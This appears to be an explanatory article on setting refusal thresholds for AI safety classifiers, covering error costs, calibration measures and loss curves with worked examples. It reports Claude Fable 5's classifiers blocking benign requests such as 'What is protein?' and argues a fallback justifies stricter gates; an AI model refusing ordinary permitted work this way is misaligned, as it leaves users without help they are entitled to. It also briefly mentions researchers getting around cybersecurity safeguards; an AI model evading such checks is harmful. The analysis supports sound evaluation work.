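# Evaluating the risk scores behind AI refusals across decision thresholds

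## Setting a refusal threshold from the costs of error

A refusal gate is the part of an AI system that determines whether a user receives the model's answer. A classifier, usually a smaller model than the one that answers, reads the request or the response and outputs a risk score p, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the content is harmful. The gate compares p with a threshold t, refusing when p ≥ t and letting the answer through otherwise. Some systems use the same method to screen for mistakes. In these systems, p is the estimated probability that the model's answer is wrong, and the model declines a question when p is too high.

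A gate can err by refusing something harmless (a false refusal) or by letting something harmful through (a miss). Lowering the threshold t reduces misses but increases false refusals. The right t therefore depends on how bad each error is, which varies from one service to the next, and on whether the scores match actual frequencies, so that one in ten cases scored 0.1 is harmful.

### The gate on Claude Fable 5

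Anthropic put a gate of this kind in front of Claude Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026. According to its launch post, separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, and about distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of early sessions had no fallback. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be strict and admitted that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. In launch week, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

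Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this strictness a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably benign but carry a small chance of harm, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. A natural interpretation is that a large margin corresponds to a low probability threshold t, although the post only draws the boundary as a line on a diagram and gives it no number.

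Anthropic has since moved the boundary several times. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. It loosened the biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it rewrote the rules that define harmful biology content and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The cybersecurity safeguards in the later Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because Anthropic now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities.

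These changes combine three effects that anyone judging a gate should consider separately. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while a new threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. A new definition of harm, such as the one that now permits vulnerability research, changes which refusals count as false.

The classifier's input also matters. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message, so a block can come from text the user never typed.

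### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a request is harmful with probability p. Write c_miss for the cost of a miss and c_false for the cost of a false refusal. Answering has an expected cost of p × c_miss, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false. The gate should refuse when answering costs at least as much:

p × c_miss ≥ (1 − p) × c_false

Collecting the terms in p gives p ≥ t, with

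t = c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the refusal threshold is t = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, t = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) gives a medical example of the second case, in which a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease considers the benefit of treating a sick patient to be 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one.

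Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be rescaled to add up to 1. A false refusal then costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The threshold loss is the sum of these costs over all cases.

The assumption of equal costs deserves some suspicion because people often make it without stating it. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts both kinds of error equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. For a safety filter, the threshold of 0.5 that equal costs imply would probably be right only by luck.

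At t = 0.05, the gate refuses every request with a score of exactly 0.05, and if the score is right, 19 out of 20 of those requests are harmless. The gate is still working as intended, and a refusal may be correct even when the user is right that the request was probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

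So far, correct decisions have been assigned zero cost. In general, all four outcomes have a value, and each error's cost is the difference between two of these values. c_miss is what the operator loses by answering a harmful request instead of refusing it, and c_false is what the operator loses by refusing a harmless one instead of answering it. Rothblum and Yona give an example from colorectal cancer screening, with values of −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a cancer that screening finds, −1 for the risks of the procedure to a healthy person and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. This makes c_miss 89 and c_false 1, so t = 1/90, or about 0.011.

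Elkan warns that such costs make sense only if they are all measured from the same baseline. This matters for a gate with a fallback. When Fable 5 wrongly refuses a request, the user loses only the difference in value between Fable's answer and Opus's. Suppose that an outright refusal costs 1, a miss costs 19, and the fallback preserves four fifths of the answer's value. Then c_false drops to 0.2 and t drops from 0.05 to 0.2/19.2, or about 0.01, so the fallback justifies a stricter gate. The cost of a miss should likewise include only the harm that Fable adds beyond what a weaker model would have supplied anyway. In the Amazon case, every model that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, so that miss added little harm.

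Costs can also differ from one case to the next, and the threshold is lower when the possible harm is greater. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above 22/142, or about 0.15. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold falls to 40/1,060, or about 0.04.

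A gate that uses only probability cannot make this adjustment on its own. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, states that the filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second worse. Developers can at least set a separate threshold for each category of harm. The default method on Google's cloud platform also uses a severity score, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a rule that blocks content when either score reaches the chosen level. Although multiplying probability by severity would be closer to the derivation above, this rule does catch content that is unlikely to be harmful but very bad if it is.

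The formula does not account for people who try to fool the classifier into giving a lower score. Anthropic's safety margin is partly a defence against them, since an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only content that was probably benign. This is a reason to set t below the value the formula gives.

### One score, several thresholds

Training a classifier takes more work than choosing a threshold, so many services use the same classifier's scores and set their own thresholds. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model. According to its guide, the model gives each category of harm a score between 0 and 1, which developers should treat as a signal for their own policy. Google's documentation gives the example of a developer of video game dialogue, who may reasonably allow more content rated "dangerous" than other developers would.

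Three examples with invented but plausible error costs show how thresholds can differ between services. For a children's homework helper, refusing a harmless question does little damage, while answering a harmful one does a great deal. If the second error is 19 times as bad as the first, the threshold is 0.05. A general chatbot has adult users who leave when it refuses too often. If a miss is four times as bad as a false refusal, its threshold is 0.2. A security firm has vetted analysts who discuss malware all day. A false refusal stops their paid work, while a miss gives them information they could have looked up. If the false refusal is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The homework helper would refuse a request with a score of 0.1, and the other two services would answer it.

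All three use the score properly, but each relies on it at a different point on the scale and assumes it is accurate there.

### Calibration and the standard scores

Setting a refusal threshold from the costs of error is justified if the risk score is calibrated, meaning that among the requests that receive a score of p, a fraction p are harmful. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 requests. It gives 800 of them a score of 0.01, and 8 of those are harmful. It gives 150 a score of 0.10, and 15 are harmful. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.80, and 40 are harmful. The observed rates are 8/800 = 0.01, 15/150 = 0.10 and 40/50 = 0.80, so the score is exactly calibrated.

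The table gives the usual measures for these requests. Those that need a threshold use 0.05, at which the gate refuses 200 requests, 55 harmful and 145 harmless.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are harmful | 63/1,000 = 0.063 |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the gate refuses | 145/937 = 0.155 |
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the gate refuses | 55/63 = 0.873 |
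| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by number of cases | 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| Brier score | Average of (outcome − score)², with outcome 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless | (7.92 + 13.50 + 8.00)/1,000 = 0.029 |
| Log loss | Average of −ln(probability given to what happened) | (44.80 + 48.76 + 25.02)/1,000 = 0.119 |

When harm is rare, most refusals can be false even if the false-positive rate seems tolerable. Here the rate is 15.5%, and 145 of the 200 refusals are false.

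An ECE of zero is rare in practice. If 30 of the 150 requests in the middle group had been harmful, the observed rate there would be 0.20 against a score of 0.10. Multiplying that gap of 0.10 by the group's 0.15 share of all requests would give an ECE of 0.015.

The Brier score and log loss penalise each case separately. A harmful request with a score of 0.10 adds (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 to the Brier total and −ln 0.10 = 2.30 to the log loss total. Log loss penalises confident errors much more heavily. If the score were 0.01, the Brier penalty would rise only to 0.98, but the log penalty would double to 4.61. Both are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q.

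### The guarantee from exact calibration

With a calibrated score, every service can use its own t as the cutoff, and no other rule based on the score alone will do better. Suppose a fraction r of the requests with score v are harmful. The average cost per request is t(1 − r) if the service refuses them and (1 − t)r if it answers them. The cost of refusing is no higher than the cost of answering exactly when r ≥ t. Calibration means that r = v, so the service should refuse exactly when v ≥ t, which is what a cutoff at t does. Since this holds at every score, the cutoff also minimizes the total cost, whatever the value of t.

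This holds for the 1,000 requests. Each column of the next table gives one service's total threshold loss at every possible cutoff. Each service weighs the errors differently, so the columns are in different units and losses can be compared only within a column.

| Requests that the gate refuses | Homework helper, t = 0.05 | Chatbot, t = 0.2 | Security firm, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.85 | 50.40 | **6.30** |
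| Scores of 0.80 | 22.35 | **20.40** | 11.30 |
| Scores of 0.10 and 0.80 | **14.85** | 35.40 | 131.30 |
| All | 46.85 | 187.40 | 843.30 |

The loss in each column is lowest in the row that corresponds to the service's own threshold. For the security firm that row is "None", because no score reaches its threshold of 0.9 and its best policy is to refuse no requests.

This result is old and has many versions. Rothblum and Yona prove that a decision-maker with a perfectly calibrated predictor never regrets using the threshold that follows from the costs, and Flores and colleagues state it as a theorem that the best threshold equals the cost ratio. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain should take it whenever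 a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain, and the forecaster doesn't need to know who will use the forecast or what they have planned.

That last feature makes calibration attractive for a shared risk score. But the guarantee only covers the best use of a given score, not whether the score is good. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In the example, it would give every request a score of 0.063. The homework helper would then refuse everything, raising its loss from 14.85 to 46.85, and the chatbot would refuse nothing. The Brier score rises from 0.029 to 0.059, while the ECE stays at zero.

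Calibration also describes a whole population, so a calibrated score can be wrong for a group within it. Suppose that 75 of the requests with a score of 0.10 come from nurses and that all 15 harmful ones come from other people. The score is still calibrated overall, but the homework helper's threshold would refuse all 75 requests from nurses, though none are harmful.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation, which is a claim of better calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the information sheet for the same model, reports the area under the precision-recall curve for 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but gives no calibration figure. The area depends only on how the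 scores rank the cases, so halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the area unchanged. OpenAI's guide adds that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

A builder will therefore nearly always work with a score that is only roughly calibrated or has been checked only on average. Rothblum and Yona imagine a threshold of 0.05 and a case with a score of 0.04. If the true rate among such cases is 0.04, the homework helper is right to answer. If it is 0.06, the helper should have refused. The same error of 0.02 makes no difference to the chatbot or the security firm. How much can each user lose when a score is only roughly calibrated, and would an average over all the scores reveal the loss?

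## Checking what standard scores can hide

An average over all the scores can look excellent while one user of the scores loses far more than necessary. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 requests. It gives 9,000 of them a score of 0.01 and 400 a score of 0.90, and both scores match the true rates of harm. The other 600, which might be in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data, get a score of 0.02, although 12% of them are harmful. The homework helper, with its threshold of 0.05, answers these 600 when it should refuse them.

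The last two columns of the table show the helper's threshold loss before and after recalibration, which replaces each group's score with its true rate.

| Score | Requests | Harmful | True rate | Loss at t = 0.05, original | Loss at t = 0.05, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.01 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 72 | 0.12 | 68.4 | 26.4 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
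| All | 10,000 | 522 | 0.0522 | 155.9 | 113.9 |

With the original scores, the helper lets through 72 harmful requests from the middle group, each adding a loss of 0.95. With the recalibrated score of 0.12, it refuses the whole group, and each of the 528 harmless requests adds a loss of 0.05. The difference of 42.0 is the helper's excess loss, or 27% of its total loss under the original scores.

A service with a threshold of 0.5 would answer the 600 requests before and after recalibration, so its excess loss is zero. The same goes for the chatbot at 0.2. Only users with thresholds between 0.02 and 0.12 lose anything by acting on the wrong score, and the usual measures barely reflect their loss:

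| Measure | Original | Recalibrated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.006 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.01945 | 0.01885 | −3% |
| Log loss | 0.0926 | 0.0854 | −8% |
| Threshold loss at t = 0.5 | 101.0 | 101.0 | None |
| Threshold loss at t = 0.05 | 155.9 | 113.9 | −27% |

Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 stays at 98%, and measures of ranking don't change either.

### What ECE leaves out

Only the middle group has a gap between score and true rate, so ECE is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006, which is very good by the usual standard. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, language models trained to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. They treat an ECE above 0.10 as poor, and none of the nine had an average ECE below that.

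ECE bounds the excess loss, here at 0.006 per request or 60 in total. But harm is rare in this example, so the helper's loss after recalibration is only 0.0114 per request, and the bound is more than half of that.

ECE also doesn't depend on where on the scale the gap lies. If the 600 requests had a score of 0.60 and a true rate of 0.70, ECE would still be 0.006, but the gap would do no harm because the helper would refuse them either way.

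The direction of the error matters too. Suppose the middle group had a score of 0.12 and a true rate of 0.02. ECE would again be 0.006, and recalibration would again lower the Brier score by 0.0006. But the helper would now refuse 588 harmless requests to stop 12 harmful ones, and its excess loss would be 18.0 instead of 42.0. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into over-confidence and under-confidence in the label that the model favours. For a gate, over-confidence means underestimating the risk when the model favours "harmless" and overestimating it when the model favours "harmful".

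Some evaluators report a second number alongside ECE. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model, reports the share of cases in which a guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the example, recalibration would reduce this share from 1.62% to 0.90%, because it lowers the confidence that the 600 requests are harmless from 0.98 to 0.88. This share gives a clearer warning than an ECE of 0.006, although the 90% cutoff is unrelated to the helper's costs.

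### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

The Brier score and log loss can also mislead, even though they are proper scoring rules. Each averages over users with different decision thresholds, and most of those thresholds may be far from that of the user who matters.

Write L(t) for the threshold loss on a single request. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes/no outcome has the form

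penalty = ∫₀¹ w(t) L(t) dt

where the weight w(t) is never negative. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Schervish's method for comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. The rules differ only in their weights, so Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use the weight function to describe each rule.

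For the Brier score, w(t) = 2 at every threshold. To check this, take a harmless request with score p. Users with thresholds up to p refuse it and lose t each, while the others lose nothing. If the request is harmful, users with thresholds above p answer it and lose 1 − t each. The two penalties are therefore

y = 0: ∫₀ᵖ 2t dt = p²

y = 1: ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²

These are the Brier penalties for a harmless and a harmful request. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state the result, but it appears in their proof.)

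For log loss, w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). One factor in the denominator cancels in each case:

y = 0: ∫₀ᵖ t/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − p)

y = 1: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ₚ¹ 1/t dt = −ln p

The same method explains why recalibration changes the Brier score so little. For a user with a threshold between 0.02 and 0.12, answering a request from the middle group has an expected cost of 0.12(1 − t), and refusing it has an expected cost of 0.88t. The difference is 0.12 − t. Since the group makes up 6% of all requests, the excess loss per request is 0.06(0.12 − t), which at t = 0.05 is 0.0042, or 42 for the 10,000 requests. Outside this range the excess loss is zero. Its contribution to the Brier score is

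2 × ∫ 0.06(0.12 − t) dt, from t = 0.02 to t = 0.12, = 0.06 × 0.10² = 0.0006

This is exactly the fall from 0.01945 to 0.01885.

Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the excess loss is only 0.0003 per request. At the helper's threshold, the excess loss is 14 times its average, but the total loss is only 1.6 times its average. This is why excess loss makes up 27% of the helper's total loss but only 3% of the Brier score.

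Most of the Brier score comes from uncertainty that recalibration cannot remove. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that moving a prediction ε away from the true risk adds only ε² to the expected score. An error of 0.10 on 6% of requests therefore adds 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006. The remaining 0.01885 comes from the mix of harmful and harmless requests within each group. Hoessly also compares two populations in which half of the cases have the outcome. Predictions that match the true risks have an expected Brier score of 0.25 if every case has a risk of one half, and 0 if every risk is 0 or 1. A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, and comparing scores from different datasets can mislead.

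Log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, about 21 at t = 0.05 compared with 4 at t = 0.5, which is why it falls by 8% in the example. It gives the same heavy weight to t = 0.95, where a false refusal counts as 19 times as bad as a miss. The Brier score puts half of its weight on thresholds above 0.5, where a false refusal counts as worse than a miss, and few people who run a safety filter would agree with that judgment. An operator who knows the threshold can avoid the problem by computing the loss at that threshold.

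### When the better average is the worse choice

Averaging over irrelevant thresholds can also lead a builder to pick the wrong classifier. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two hypothetical models that rank patients equally well, for a disease that affects 20% of them. The model that underestimates the risk has a Brier score of 0.1540, while the one that overestimates it has a worse score of 0.1708.

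Suppose the treatment threshold t is 5%. Assel and colleagues compare the models by net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus t/(1 − t) times the share treated needlessly. Higher is better, and the overestimating model has a net benefit of 0.1583, compared with 0.1483 for the other model. Its threshold loss is about 0.040 per patient, compared with 0.049 for the other. Choosing the model with the better Brier score would therefore raise the loss by almost a quarter.

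Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment range from a risk of 1.66% to 3%. They trained one model to emphasize the 2% threshold. Its overall Brier score was much worse than that of a standard version (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its loss within the recommended range was about 18% lower.

Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score does not measure clinical value and recommend net benefit instead. Flores and colleagues defend averaging, but only over plausible thresholds. The integral supports this narrower criticism, since the Brier score adds up the right kind of loss but includes implausible thresholds. Measures that fix a single cutoff have a related problem. Tests of guard models often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of refusals that are correct) with recall. Assel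 and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found that F1 was highest for a test with fewer false alarms, even though missing a cancer could be fatal.

### Wrong forecasts of the loss

The service with a threshold of 0.5 takes the right action on all 10,000 requests, but the original scores still give a wrong estimate of the consequences.

An operator can use scores to estimate how much harm a gate will let through before anyone has labelled the requests. The service answers the 9,000 requests scored 0.01 and the 600 scored 0.02. If the scores were right, 90 + 12 = 102 of these requests would be harmful, but 90 + 72 = 162 are. The service's threshold loss is therefore 101 instead of the predicted 71. The scores underestimate the homework helper's misses by the same number, so its loss is 155.9 instead of the predicted 98.9.

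Recalibration corrects both forecasts, but only the helper acts differently as a result. The service at 0.5 still benefits from knowing the risk, which could affect whether it launches the product or how many people it hires to handle complaints.

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied this second problem in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*. They call the absolute difference between the predicted and actual average loss the reliability gap. They consider regression, where the outcome is a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, and the forecast is a probability distribution over its possible values. A hospital might book a new patient if the current one is likely enough to leave within three days. Different hospitals can use the same forecasts but set different time limits and assign different losses to errors.

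Average calibration, the standard requirement in regression, means that outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, below its 20% point 20% of the time, and so on. This can hold for all patients together but fail among those the hospital treats as likely to leave soon. Sahoo and colleagues therefore require it separately on each side of every possible decision boundary, and call this threshold calibration. They prove that the reliability gap is zero for every threshold decision and every weighting of the two kinds of error if and only if the forecaster is threshold calibrated. The loss is a weighted sum of the two error rates, so a forecaster that predicts both rates correctly also predicts the loss.

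They tested the idea with simulated decision-makers who had different thresholds and costs. On hospital stays and a standard protein dataset, recalibrating for threshold calibration reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did. Recalibrating for average calibration was less dependable and, on the protein data, widened the gap at some thresholds. As with the service at 0.5, the main benefit was better forecasts of losses, while the losses themselves stayed similar to those under the uncalibrated forecaster.

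The results do not transfer directly to a refusal gate, whose outcome is only yes or no. The analogous condition is that the average score on each side of the cutoff equals the share of harmful requests there. If this holds at every possible cutoff, the score is fully calibrated, because comparing neighbouring cutoffs isolates the requests with a single score. Meeting the condition at one cutoff is much weaker. Sahoo and colleagues also assume that predictions do not influence outcomes, which users would break by rephrasing a request after a refusal.

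### Errors that cancel

A system can also forecast its loss correctly and still take the wrong action. If only 30 of the 9,000 lowest-scoring requests in the example were harmful, instead of 90, the helper's answered requests would contain 30 + 72 = 102 harmful ones, exactly as the scores predict, and its forecast of the total loss would be correct too. But it would still answer the 600 requests that it should refuse, and its excess loss would still be 42.0.

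ECE can miss the problem in the same way. Real classifiers produce so many different scores that evaluators usually group nearby ones into bins and compare each bin's average score with its observed rate. With ten bins of equal width, the scores of 0.01 and 0.02 fall into the same bin. The average score and the observed rate in that bin are both 102/9,600, so ECE is zero. Without binning, it would be 0.012. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel out.

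Errors can also cancel in top-label ECE, even without bins, because it compares the model's confidence in its predicted label with how often that label is correct. Suppose half of all requests have a score of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.2, and the other half have a score of 0.9 and a true rate of 1.0. The confidence in the predicted label is 0.9 for every request, and that label is correct 80% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.9, and top-label ECE is zero even though both scores are too low.

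| Risk score | True rate of harm | Predicted label | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Harmless | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Harmful | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The confidence is 0.9 in both rows and the average accuracy is also 0.9, so top-label ECE is zero. Yet every score is 0.1 too low, so ECE computed on the probability of harm is 0.1. A user with a threshold of 0.15 answers the requests in the first row and loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.085 per request overall. Refusing them would reduce the loss to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.060. The user could avoid 29% of the loss, even though the reported calibration is perfect.

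*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives a medical example. A model diagnoses one disease in one group of patients and a different disease in another group of equal size, assigning each diagnosis a probability of 0.6. The diagnosis is correct for 20% of the first group and all of the second. Overall accuracy is therefore 60%, which matches the stated probability even though 0.6 is wrong for both groups.

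They found a milder form of this in an image classifier with ten categories. Among images with a confidence of around 0.55, overall accuracy matched confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the classifier predicted one category and 0.9 when it predicted another. To catch this, they measure the error between confidence and accuracy separately for each predicted category. Across four image classifiers, the error measured this way was often two to three times as large as the error calculated over all categories together.

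Many papers call the pooled version ECE and some call it top-label ECE, but Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label ECE" for their stricter version. Readers therefore need the formula to tell which version was used to evaluate a guard model. Liu and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy, and so does *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which introduces a guard for images and text. A low value computed this way does not rule out a score that underestimates harm at every level.

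### A calibrated score that makes a poor gate

Suppose the operator in the original example switches to the base-rate predictor described earlier, which is perfectly calibrated. Its score of 0.0522 is just above the homework helper's threshold, so the helper refuses all 10,000 requests. Of these, 9,478 are harmless, so the threshold loss is 9,478 × 0.05 = 473.9, compared with 155.9 for the miscalibrated classifier.

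Other users would not benefit from the change either. The miscalibrated classifier has the lower loss at thresholds above 0.01 and below 0.90, and the two are equal everywhere else. The integral therefore shows that no proper scoring rule can favour the base-rate score. For example, its Brier score is 0.0495, compared with 0.0194 for the classifier.

Ehm and colleagues discuss the same kind of predictor, which is called the climatological forecaster in weather forecasting. It is ideal for someone who has no information about the individual case, but a forecaster who has such information and uses it correctly does at least as well in every decision. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the climatological forecaster also satisfies threshold calibration. The helper would forecast its own loss exactly, at 473.9. Recalibration could not reduce that loss, because the score already matches the observed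 rate. To reduce it, the operator would need a classifier that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

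## Plotting the loss at every threshold

A loss curve plots users' loss from a risk score at every threshold from 0 to 1. Users who know their threshold can read their loss from the curve, and the operator of a shared classifier can see which users a faulty score harms. Drawing the curve requires only a set of requests with their scores and correct labels.

### Drawing and reading the curve

For each threshold t:

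1. Refuse every request with p ≥ t and answer the rest.
2. Count the false refusals F and the misses M.
3. Plot the loss, tF + (1 − t)M, against t.

Two reference lines show the loss without a classifier. Refusing everything adds t to the loss for each harmless request, and answering everything adds 1 − t for each harmful one. A score is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve lies below both lines there. Another curve shows the loss for the recalibrated score, and the vertical gap between the two curves is the excess loss.

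The table does this for the 10,000 requests in the three-group example, where recalibration raises the middle group's score from 0.02 to 0.12. The error counts are for the original scores.

| t | False refusals | Misses | Loss, original | Loss, recalibrated | Refuse everything | Answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9,478 | 0 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 519.4 |
| 0.015 | 568 | 90 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 142.2 | 514.2 |
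| 0.03 | 40 | 162 | 158.3 | 104.3 | 284.3 | 506.3 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 162 | 155.9 | 113.9 | 473.9 | 495.9 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 162 | 149.8 | 137.8 | 947.8 | 469.8 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 162 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 4,739.0 | 261.0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 522 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 9,004.1 | 26.1 |

The gate's decisions change only when t passes one of the scores, so the curve consists of straight lines. At t = 0.02 the original curve jumps from 99.6 to 159.6, because the gate stops refusing the 600 requests in the middle group. Their score is 0.02 but 12% of them are harmful, so answering them adds 600 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 60 to the loss. If their score were right, refusing and answering them would give the same loss at that threshold and there would be no jump, which is why the recalibrated curve has none.

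The curve jumps up where a score is too low and down where it is too high. The size of the jump is the number of cases with that score times the gap between the score and the true rate. Here the only jump is 60, and dividing it by 10,000 gives the ECE, 0.006. Unlike the ECE, the curve shows which users lose. Those with thresholds just above 0.02 lose the most.

With a real classifier, nearly every case has its own score, so most jumps are noise. The gap between the original and recalibrated curves is a better guide than the jumps. Flores and colleagues estimate the true rates with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the cases by score and merges neighbours until the observed rate never falls as the score rises. They fit it to the test cases, which tends to make the recalibrated curve look better than it would on new data.

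Each value of t represents a user with a different weighting of the two errors, so it makes sense to compare two curves at the same t but not two points on the same curve. A loss curve falls to zero at both ends because one of the errors has no weight there, so its lowest point is not the best threshold.

### Forecast dominance

Ehm and colleagues call these plots Murphy diagrams, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who described similar ones in 1977. They use the diagrams to check whether one predictor dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. This is true exactly when its loss is no higher than the other's at any threshold.

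The proof uses the fact that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the threshold losses. If one predictor's loss curve is nowhere higher than another's, its average loss is no higher under any non-negative weights. Conversely, if its curve is higher at some threshold, a rule with all its weight on that threshold is still proper and gives the other predictor a lower loss.

A program can check for dominance by testing a finite number of thresholds. Ehm and colleagues show that it only needs to compare the curves at each score that either predictor gives, on both sides of any jump.

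In the example, the recalibrated score dominates the original. Replacing scores with true rates always has this effect, because no other rule based on the same scores can do better at any threshold. Dominance is much less common between predictors from different sources. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public in an online forecasting survey, on 21 events. They found dominance in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but another did best between 0.02 and 0.04, where a strict safety filter might operate.

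They also compared professional forecasts of US recessions with a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower loss at every threshold, but the difference was clearly larger than sampling error only at low thresholds. In *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, Ehm and Krüger (2018) developed a test that starts from the assumption that one predictor dominates a second. The test rejects this assumption only if the second predictor's advantage at some thresholds is too large to be due to chance.

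### Two calibrated scores that suit different users

Two scores can both be perfectly calibrated without either dominating the other. Score A is the recalibrated score from the example. Score B comes from a different classifier, which cannot distinguish the middle group from the lowest-risk one, so it gives all 9,600 of these requests their combined rate of harm, 162/9,600 = 0.0169. However, it splits the 400 riskiest requests into two groups of 200. It gives one group a score of 1.0, and all of those requests are harmful. It gives the other a score of 0.8, and 160 of those are harmful.

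| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.01885 | 0.01913 |
| Loss at t = 0.05 | 113.9 | 155.9 |
| Loss at t = 0.5 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| Loss at t = 0.85 | 58.3 | 48.3 |

At t = 0.05, the gate with score B answers the 600 requests that it refuses with score A, and lets through 72 more harmful ones. At t = 0.85, the gate with score A refuses all 400 risky requests. Its 40 false refusals add 40 × 0.85 = 34.0 to the loss, and its 162 misses add 162 × 0.15 = 24.3. With score B, the gate refuses only the 200 requests that are certain to be harmful, so it makes no false refusals, and its 322 misses add 322 × 0.15 = 48.3.

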